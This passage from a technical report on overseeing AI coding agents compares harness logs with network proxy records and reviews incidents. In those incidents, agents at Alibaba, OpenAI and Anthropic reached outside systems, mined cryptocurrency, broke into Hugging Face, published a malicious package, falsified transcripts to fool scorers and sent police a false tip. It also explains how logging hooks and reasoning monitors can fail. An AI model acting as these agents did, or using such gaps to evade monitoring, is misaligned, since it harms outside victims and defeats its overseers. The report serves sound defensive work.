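If an operator did use the detector to block actions, false positives would be more disruptive, because each one would interrupt the agent's work instead of adding to a reviewer's list. Suppose a task involves 20 harmless tool runs and errors are independent. The task has a 56% chance of finishing without a wrongful block at a false positive rate of 2.9%, and a 3% chance at a rate of 16.5%. In practice the errors would cluster, so some tasks would fail repeatedly while others never did.

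Blocking also works best with checks that can assess a single request before it leaves. Destination and content rules can do this almost instantly, and a language-model judge can do it if the agent can wait a few seconds. A pattern such as a slow scan is harder to block because no single connection proves it, so the detector can recognise it only after much of it has happened.

An operator could therefore let rules block the clear cases, hold uploads to unfamiliar hosts for a judge or a person to review, and leave the remaining patterns to a trained detector that only raises alerts. A late alert can still limit the damage if it triggers an automatic response, such as pausing the sandbox and cancelling the credentials that the tool could read. With 290 false alarms in 10,000 runs, the operator needs to be able to undo that response easily. Pausing a container is easier to undo than cancelling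 a key that other systems also use.

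## Checking the network record against the harness's own log

An alert from a detector is hard to judge without knowing what the agent was working on. The harness log, the record of prompts, tool calls and results that the harness writes or exports, often shows this. The log can also be incomplete or wrong, so an operator who keeps both it and the network record can check each against the other.

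### What the harness records

Claude Code and Codex can each produce a transcript, run hooks and export telemetry.

A transcript records one session in a file on the machine where the agent runs. Anthropic states that Claude Code deletes its transcripts after 30 days by default. It also states that their format changes between versions, so any update can break software that parses them. Transcripts can also lose detail when the harness compacts a long conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* suggests backing up the transcript just before compaction.

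A hook is a program or web request that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before or after a tool call. It receives the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier for the call. A hook that runs before the call can block it or change its arguments, and one that runs afterwards can add the result to an audit trail. In Claude Code, tool calls by sub-agents trigger the same hooks. Codex's hooks have more gaps. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, they intercept file edits, calls to MCP servers and simple shell commands, but miss web searches and some commands that use a newer shell mechanism. OpenAI calls them "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary".

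Harness telemetry uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending records of a program's activity to a collection server. Anthropic divides Claude Code's telemetry into metrics (running totals), log events (records of each prompt, model request and tool result) and traces (which link a prompt to everything that followed from it). OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists similar events for Codex, including a snippet of each tool's output.

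Both harnesses leave this export off by default. Even when it is on, Claude Code's events normally omit the text of prompts, responses and tool arguments, so a reviewer might learn that a shell command ran for four seconds but not what the command was. Each kind of text has a separate setting to include it. With tool details on, Claude Code exports shell commands in full but truncates other arguments longer than 512 characters.

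### Who can change the log or switch it off

| Record | Who can change it or switch it off | What limits this |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Any person or program that can write to the developer's files | Nothing, once the file is on disk |
| Claude Code hooks | Developers | They can't disable hooks that an administrator has set |
| Codex hooks | Developers | An administrator can force the feature on and add hooks that developers can't disable |
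| Claude Code telemetry | Developers and, in part, the project's settings file | An administrator can fix the destination, the credentials and the types of data exported |
| Codex telemetry | Developers | Codex ignores telemetry settings in project files |

An administrator of Claude Code has to lock both the collection server's address and the types of data Claude Code exports. If only the address is locked, a developer can still turn off the export of a data type. A project's settings file can also turn it off unless another setting overrides the file, and a coding agent often has permission to edit project files.

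Hooks can also fail. Anthropic says that if a hook crashes or times out, Claude Code normally carries out the tool call anyway, though since version 2.1.295 an operator can set a hook to block the call instead. Codex also continues with the call if a hook returns certain fields it doesn't support. A mistyped file name can therefore leave a company with a logging hook that never runs, while its agents work as usual.

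### Sending records off the machine

Once a record is on another machine that the agent can't access, the agent can't edit it. How long the record takes to get there depends on the method.

The quickest way to record tool calls off the machine is a hook that sends each call to a server before the tool runs. If the operator also sets the hook to block on failure, the tool can't start until the server has acknowledged the record. The server then has an entry for every call the hook covers, even if the command destroys the machine, but the agent can't use its tools while the server is down.

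Telemetry arrives with a delay. By default, Claude Code sends log events every five seconds and metrics every minute, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*. Codex sends events in batches and sends any that remain when it shuts down. A crash can lose events that haven't been sent. Claude Code numbers its events from zero in each process, so a missing number can reveal a loss.

The proxy provides another check, because the exports cross the network too. If model requests continue for several minutes and no exports follow, the log has probably stopped. This can happen by accident. For example, Claude Code can use a script to get its credentials for the collection server, and if the script fails, the server receives nothing until the script works again.

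Exporting a log entry quickly protects it from changes, but if the harness records a false result, the server still receives a false result.

### A second copy and separate evidence

The proxy's copy of the model traffic usually doesn't confirm the tool results in the harness log, even though a different program recorded it, because the harness supplies both copies. If a tool uploads two files but prints "0 files uploaded", the false line will appear in both the log and the model traffic.

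The model's tool calls are different because they come from the provider, so the proxy's copy is good evidence of what the model requested. Comparing that copy with the harness's log can expose a deleted entry or show that the harness ran something else. Such a mismatch may have an innocent cause, since a hook can rewrite a command before it runs.

Tool traffic is separate evidence of what happened. The two uploads need network connections regardless of what the tool prints, and the proxy can record each connection's destination and how much data it carried. This is why ShieldNet could detect hidden attacks that models reading only the agent's trace missed.

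The table compares the records, assuming that the proxy decrypts traffic and runs on a machine the agent can't access.

| | Harness log | Network record |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Gives the tool, the session, the permission decision and often the user | Gives addresses and content, which software must link to a tool call |
| Coverage | Local and remote tool calls, but not what a script does inside a call | Traffic that passes through the proxy, but not local effects |
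| Independence from the agent | Low, because the program that runs the agent writes it | High for tool traffic, low for tool results in the model traffic |
| Tamper resistance | Low for local files, higher after export | High |
| Delay | None for hooks, seconds for telemetry | None |
| Upkeep | Settings, hooks and changing formats | Certificates, routes, exemptions and changing formats |
| Privacy | The operator chooses which text to include | The proxy receives everything, including credentials, and has to remove what it shouldn't keep |

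The log also holds some facts that never cross the network. Claude Code can record who approved a tool call, whether the call asked to run outside the sandbox, and when the session switched to a mode with fewer permission checks. These facts help investigators distinguish an action that the developer approved from one that nobody reviewed.

### The five harms in both records

The next table assumes that the operator has turned on full tool details in the harness log.

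| Harm | Harness log | Network record | What a comparison adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets out | The file read and any upload the agent ordered openly | The destination and, after decryption, the secret | An upload with no tool call to explain it |
| Running a tool with hidden malicious code | An ordinary call and an ordinary result | The tool's own connections | A connection that the tool's stated purpose doesn't require |
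| Scanning or entering other systems | The command, if it includes the target | Attempts that reach the proxy or the firewall | Targets that the command doesn't mention |
| Deleting local files | An open delete command, but not a deletion inside a script | Only a copy of the same command and its reported output | Almost nothing, so the operator needs kernel records or backups |
| Committing a backdoor | The edit and the commit's identifier | A copy of the edit and, later, the push | A pushed commit that the log doesn't contain |

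Claude Code can log the identifier of each successful commit, and a push over HTTPS also includes the new commit's identifier. Comparing the two takes little effort and helps a reviewer decide which code to read first, though a mismatch may only mean that the developer added a commit by hand or reorganised the project's history. If the agent made the commit openly, the identifiers will match whether or not the code contains a backdoor, so someone still has to review the code.

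### Matching the records

An operator should match the records by the strongest available evidence first.

1. Match by identifier. A tool call's identifier in the model traffic also appears in hooks and in Claude Code's telemetry. Claude Code also logs the provider's identifier for each model request and can log one that it generates itself and sends in a header. That second identifier is useful when a request fails before the provider answers.
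2. Match by process. Most package managers and scripts don't put a tool call's identifier in their requests. A sensor on the machine can follow a connection back through its parent processes to the shell that the harness started, as AgentSight does.
3. Match by time. Claude Code logs when a tool finished and how long it took. If a tool finished at 14:00:10 after four seconds, a connection it opened should have begun between 14:00:06 and 14:00:10, give or take any difference between the clocks.

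With tracing on, the first step can also cover some tool traffic, because Claude Code adds a trace identifier to web requests for MCP servers and passes it to shell commands. Programs run by those commands use the identifier only if they were written to. By default, Claude Code omits the identifier if the operator has changed the model provider's address, for example to that of a reverse proxy, but a separate setting restores it.

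An identifier can be false, because the client supplies it. Toyoda and colleagues reduce this problem in guardscope by sending identifiers with the requests. The control under test has to copy each identifier from the request it handled, so the researchers can detect invented ones. They also label results "self-reported" when no kernel sensor was running. Operators could similarly label each match by whether it rests on an identifier, a process or only a time.

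Some mismatches in the model traffic have routine causes. If the proxy recorded a tool call but the log has no result for it, somebody may have rejected the call, which Claude Code records as a separate decision. If the proxy recorded more model requests than the log, the harness may have been retrying, since Claude Code logs a single error event only after it gives up. The extra requests may also be ones the harness doesn't log, like the safety checks that Le and colleagues found.

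### An example with 158 entries to explain

In this invented example, an agent works for an hour. According to the harness log, 120 tool calls should have used the network. The proxy recorded 150 tool connections, of which 112 each match a different logged call. That leaves eight calls found only in the log and 38 connections found only in the network record, for a total of 158 separate entries.

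| Group | Innocent explanations | Harmful explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 in both | The tool did what the log describes | The tool also sent data it shouldn't have | Compare the host and the amount of data with the command |
| 8 only in the log | The package was already in a local cache, the tool ran on the provider's servers, the command failed early, or two calls shared a connection | The traffic avoided the proxy, or the tool reported work it never did | Search the firewall's log for direct connections, then check whether the proxy was running |
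| 38 only on the network | The harness sent usage reports, one installation opened several connections, or an MCP server refreshed its data | A tool contains hidden code, an earlier command left a program running, or somebody deleted log entries | Sort by host and data sent, then find the process, and search the model traffic for a missing call |

Matching by time alone would hide some of these problems. Suppose the 38 extra connections arrived at random during the hour. The chance that at least one falls within a window of *w* seconds is

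1 − e^(−38*w*/3600)

The chance of a coincidental match is about 10% for a 10-second window and 47% for a test run that takes a minute, so a time match for a long command is almost useless as evidence. The operator should accept such a match only if the command would plausibly contact that host.

Suppose the checks then explain most of the unmatched entries. Of the eight calls, four used cached packages, two were searches on the provider's servers and one reused an open connection. Of the 38 connections, 16 carried the harness's usage reports and update checks, 14 came from package installations and five from an MCP server refreshing its documentation. One call and three connections remain unexplained.

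The harness's log lists a download as successful, but neither the proxy nor the firewall recorded it. If the file is on the disk, it probably arrived by a route the operator doesn't monitor, and the operator should repeat the acceptance test before running another agent. If the file isn't there, the tool reported a download that never happened.

The three connections each sent 2 MB to a public file-sharing service during a test run. The log for those minutes contains only the test command and a message that every test passed. Many projects upload test reports, so the operator should first check whether the project's configuration explains the connections. If it doesn't, the operator should pause the sandbox and use kernel records to find which program opened them and which files it had read.

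Toyoda and colleagues treat every unmatched event as a finding if the control should have inspected that kind of event. This works when a program replays 15 known actions. Real sessions would produce more findings than reviewers could handle, so the operator should write rules for groups of unmatched events that have been explained, limiting each rule to one program and one host.

### Judging the order and its effects together

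AgentBouncer, which Joos and Pradel presented in November 2026, combines the two kinds of evidence while the agent is working. It is the system from the patch-tool example, which holds each operation a tool attempts and reads web requests through a proxy. It decides what to allow in these steps:

1. The harness tells AgentBouncer when a tool call starts and ends, and passes along the call and the reason the model gave for it.
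2. A list of 60 rules allows routine operations, such as reading system libraries. Stored decisions settle operations like ones the system has already judged.
3. A language model, called the arbiter, judges the rest. It receives the developer's task, the tool call, the model's reason and the operation.
4. The arbiter refuses anything unsafe. For other operations, the less the task seems to need them, the more certain the arbiter has to be that they are safe.
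5. A refused operation fails with a permission error, and the agent receives an explanation.

The harness marks when each call starts and ends, so AgentBouncer doesn't have to match events to calls afterwards. Poor matching can cause false alarms. A rival system, AgentSentinel, raised 36 false alarms in runs without an attack, and 29 of them came mostly from judging an event against an outdated tool call.

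Joos and Pradel tested 340 attacks while an agent was fixing real software bugs. They tried each of 85 harmful goals in four ways: as an instruction added to the task, inside a malicious tool, in a script planted on the machine, and in project code that ran with the tests. They also ran 85 tasks without an attack.

| Defence | What it judged | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack |
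|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Drift | The task, tool calls and results | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happened | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, by fixed rules | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama Guard | Each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentBouncer | Tool calls and their effects, in advance | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer without the arbiter | Effects, by fixed rules | 0% | 8.2% |

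One task accounts for 1.2 percentage points, so small differences in the last column mean little. Llama Guard stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only by refusing most of the agent's work. AgentBouncer without its arbiter had the same problem.

The attacks hidden in tools and project code are the best evidence for checking the effects of an agent's actions as well as its tool calls. Drift, which had only the kind of information in a harness log, stopped none of them, while AgentBouncer stopped 93%. When the harmful command was openly in the task, 5.9% of attacks succeeded against AgentSpec and 12.9% against AgentBouncer. AgentSpec's rules were tuned to the collection that the attacks came from, so its result probably overstates how well it works. Still, checking the tool call can work well when the call itself reveals the harm.

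Joos and Pradel did not test an arbiter that was given the operations but not the tool call, so their results don't show how much the tool call helped. One example suggests that the arbiter's decision often depends on the network request. In an attack that read a configuration file and posted it to an outside server, the arbiter usually allowed the read, which was harmless by itself, but refused the upload every time.

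AgentBouncer added 47 seconds (79%) and $0.0036 in model costs (38%) to an average task. That delay would annoy a waiting developer but matters less for an unattended agent. The arbiter wrongly refused something in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of calls failed as a result. Most of the wrong refusals in the attack runs blocked a lookup of user names, which file-listing programs can do without.

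Most of the 36 successful attacks took only a first step, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Others succeeded because the arbiter receives the name of a file that a program wants to change but not the new text. Five of 20 attempts to add malicious code to a shell's startup file succeeded. The missing text also makes it hard for the arbiter to recognise a backdoor in a source file. The experiments used only one, simple harness. The operator also has to connect AgentBouncer to the harness, which may be impossible with a closed product.

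### Whether one record is enough

The case for relying on the harness log alone is mostly practical. The log already names the tool, the session and the decision to allow the call, which a reviewer could only infer from a network record. Exporting it takes a few settings, with no interception CA to protect and no programs that break because they reject a certificate. It also covers open deletions and edits, including two of the five example harms that may create no tool traffic. The case is strong for a small team that worries mainly about a well-meaning agent's mistakes, because the agent will usually make them in plain commands.

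The harness's log is most detailed about what the harness handles itself. When a package or a test script does something harmful, the log may show only a normal command and a normal result, and more detailed settings won't help. Relying on the log also takes more work than it seems to, because someone has to lock the settings and notice if the export stops. Anthropic supplies only the raw events, so the operator has to build the alerts.

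The network record doesn't depend on the harness vendor's logging. A closed harness may have no usable hooks or export, and an update may change what it logs, but it still has to reach its model. A proxy on another machine also keeps its record if the agent damages the harness's log. However, a closed harness may be hard to intercept too, because it can pin certificates or use a message format that nobody outside the company has documented. For anything that happens locally, the proxy has little more than the harness's own report.

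Much of the matching described above needs no decryption. A proxy that records only the server name, the time and the amount of data can show that a test run sent 6 MB to a file-sharing service. This proxy needs no CA and stores no prompts or passwords. An operator can start with an exported log and this simpler network record, then decrypt the traffic of agents that use third-party tools or hold valuable credentials.

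## What recent incidents show about the two kinds of record

In 2025 and 2026, agents at Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic reached systems outside their tasks, and all three companies published accounts of how they found out. The accounts show which record held the evidence, what alerted the company, how long that took and whether anyone acted. Nearly all of the agents were in training or tests, and the companies' transcripts of these runs serve the same purpose as a harness log.

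### A firewall alert at Alibaba

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team at Alibaba trained ROME, a model for coding agents. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens behavior that earns a reward. The agents worked in sandboxes, and a proxy relayed all their requests to the model. Each request contained the full conversation, including the agent's earlier tool calls. The team built the proxy to make training match the finished product, so nobody was using it to look for harmful actions.

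The first warning came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a faulty network setting or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs.

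The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its records of the training runs. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes when the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs contained the calls that started it. No task included instructions to take these actions. In the most striking case, the agent opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. The team also found that it had used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

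The team misjudged the cause of the firewall alerts until it checked the model's logs. The timing of the alerts matched the logs across many episodes, and the logged tool calls confirmed the connection. The account gives no dates, so it is unknown how long the team took to find the cause. It could probably have found it sooner by giving each run its own network address or token, as V7's system does, because the first alert would then have identified a particular run. The team responded by classifying the unsafe behavior in its logs and training the model on examples of safe behavior.

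### Three alerts at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. They had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through an internal service they were allowed to use for downloading software packages. OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence of events.

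| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team noticed an agent using the package service to exchange messages, and some forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the messages |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged port sweeps, which are searches for open services on other machines | Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
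| July 5 | Monitoring raised an alert after heavy agent activity had made the package service unavailable | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its data |
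| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The June 27 alert was correct and came two weeks before the intrusion. Responders traced it to the right test and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other machines. They had the evidence they needed but made the wrong decision. OpenAI doesn't explain their reasoning, but a port sweep is easy to excuse in a cybersecurity test, where attacking machines is the task. A written rule about which machines the agents could contact would have left less to the responders' judgment.

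The alert on July 19, eight days after the intrusion began, was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI, so the company learned of its role in the Hugging Face break-in almost by accident. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its own investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server, so the victim's records contained a clue to the attack's origin too.

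#### What the package service's traffic contained

A record of connections alone would have shown little about what the agents were doing, because they had permission to contact the package service. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counted more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents exchanged through the service between July 8 and July 13 (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). By its count, about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

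The requests contained the messages, so a proxy that read the requests could have recorded the messages. OpenAI didn't strictly need a proxy, because the service also stored the messages, and METR later analysed a copy of them. An automatic check of either record could have looked for agents writing to the service when their work only required downloads.

OpenAI also had a detailed record of some agents' web access. In one training run, agents could reach the web through an internal caching service, which logged them writing a file to a Hugging Face repository on May 26, more than six weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the incident that Hugging Face announced. Still, an agent that writes to an outside site with someone else's credentials is worth an alert in any training run.

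#### Falsified transcripts

METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. These findings could both be true if the stored logs were intact but contained a false account of which commands had run.

METR's figure is approximate because it delegated much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. They were mostly trying to convince an automatic scorer that they had solved their tasks properly. An operator can therefore get false entries even if the agent isn't trying to deceive the people overseeing it, which is another reason to keep the proxy's record of tool traffic.

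#### Would monitoring the reasoning have helped?

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The first breach was early on July 11, so this alert would have come at least nine days before the one on July 19.

The claim is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident and gives no false positive rate. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and responders had already let one run continue. Most operators also couldn't add such a monitor to a proxy, because providers don't return the model's raw reasoning.

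OpenAI plans to monitor the reasoning and actions of every model that has tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts will page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Responders on June 27 knew that the port sweeps were real, so this rule would probably have led them to pause the run.

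OpenAI plans to restrict network access, starting with a short list of approved destinations. High-risk workloads will have no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a restricted service that supplies cached web content. Firewalls separate from the sandbox will enforce these limits. OpenAI will also check approved connections for intrusions, data theft and unusual volumes of data. These checks are the change most relevant to the package service, because it was an approved destination. OpenAI doesn't say whether they will use decrypted content.

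### Transcripts that nobody had searched

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, the company had found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected.

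The evidence had been in the transcripts all along. The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so it took nearly three months at least for anyone to find it, and they did so only because of another company's announcement. Anthropic then acted quickly, stopping all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and contacting the affected organisations on July 27. The two it had reached by the time it published its account had not noticed anything.

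One outside system did react within hours. In one incident, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real computers had downloaded and run it.

#### Why the first search missed an incident

To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts for the review, and the agent missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and then found a fourth incident, which had happened in January, at least six months earlier.

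Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

That initial scan looked for indirect evidence of internet access, which a firewall can record directly. A log of outgoing connections would have shown which test environments had reached the internet, without decrypting any content or requiring anyone to guess which transcripts to search. In a test that should connect only to the model, any other outside connection is a reason to stop. One of the four incidents would have been especially easy to spot, because Claude scanned about 9,000 targets.

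There would also have been time to intervene. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an alert within minutes could have stopped most of it. In its July account, Anthropic acknowledges that it and the company that built the tests could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, which suggests that at least some network logs existed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why the transcripts had gone unread. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only used automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can reveal common problems but often misses rare ones. Three of the four incidents were each confined to a single run, and a hypothetical review of 10% of transcripts would miss such an incident nine times out of ten.

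Anthropic now asks outside testers to monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, and to end any run that exceeds its permitted scope. It also asks them to verify network isolation before every test, a check much like the acceptance test described earlier. Anthropic's own new monitor checks tool calls before they run, so it can prevent an action as well as report it.

#### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

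Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Separate monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run missed the PyPI incident. Claude had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led them to classify the run as harming nobody.

Anthropic's staff had also trusted what the model said it believed. In July, the company reported that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, after more tests, the company concluded that Claude had disregarded considerable evidence that they were not, and that the company should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's stated beliefs.

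These results make OpenAI's claim about monitoring reasoning look less general. Such a monitor may work well when agents openly discuss breaking the rules, as many did in the Hugging Face incident, and fail when the model's reasoning concludes that its actions are harmless. A network record avoids this problem, but interpreting it requires context. Many developers routinely publish packages on PyPI, so the connection would have been suspicious only because the test was meant to be offline.

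### A false police tip found after 72 days

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases, which the company considers much less severe. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page where Philadelphia police collect tips about an unsolved homicide, it invented a sighting and submitted it through the form.

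Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which draws on reports by TechCrunch and the BBC, dates the tip to July 18 and its discovery to September 28, which matches the reported delay of 72 days. Anthropic told the police nine or ten days later, as accounts differ on whether the date was October 7 or 8. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

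According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic eventually found the tip in its own test logs. The police also had a copy, but the notification email went to spam.

A list of allowed hosts would have been little use in a test where the agent visited random websites. Without decryption, the tip would have looked like a small amount of data going to a page the agent had a reason to visit. A proxy that decrypted the request could have recorded the false statement and held the tip for review. But the agent's transcript contained the same statement, so decryption would have added no new information about the tip, only a chance to block it.

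The wording of the policy also mattered. Anthropic had told Claude not to create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out forms. A language-model judge that applied only those instructions might have allowed the tip. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's new tools blocked every case in the October account in the company's tests. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring is reliable.

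### Unread records and the value of decryption

These accounts cover seven main incidents, counting Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents separately. In all seven, a record contained evidence of the agent's actions before anyone understood what had happened. In the five at Anthropic, nobody found that evidence until a later search. At Alibaba and OpenAI, network or security alerts reached staff much earlier, but the staff misjudged the cause or the danger.

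In these seven incidents, reading existing records sooner would have helped more often than collecting new ones. The incidents can't show how often agents cause harm without leaving a record, because a company would be unlikely to discover such a case, let alone publish it.

Decrypted content would have made the most difference in incidents where the agent used a permitted destination. The table is an inference from the published accounts, because none of the companies tested what an intercepting proxy would have recorded.

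| Case | What a record without decryption could show | What decrypted content would add |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | Connections to forbidden or unusual destinations | Details of what the agent sent, where the protocol was readable |
| OpenAI's package service | Heavy use of a permitted service | The agents' messages and their requests for outside material |
| Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents | Internet connections from tests that should have had none | Whether the agent had attacked a system or only contacted it |
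| The police tip | A small upload to a website the agent was visiting | The false statement, before it reached the police |

For ROME and Anthropic's four incidents, the destination alone was enough to raise an alarm. OpenAI's case is mixed, because port sweeps exposed the agents on June 27 without anyone having to read their messages. Only the police tip would have been almost impossible to recognise from connection data.

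The upload that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model attempted in Cohere's test never left the sandbox, so a delay in reading the record would not have exposed any data. A proxy would also have had nothing to decrypt. The evidence of what the model tried to send was in the trace of its tool calls.
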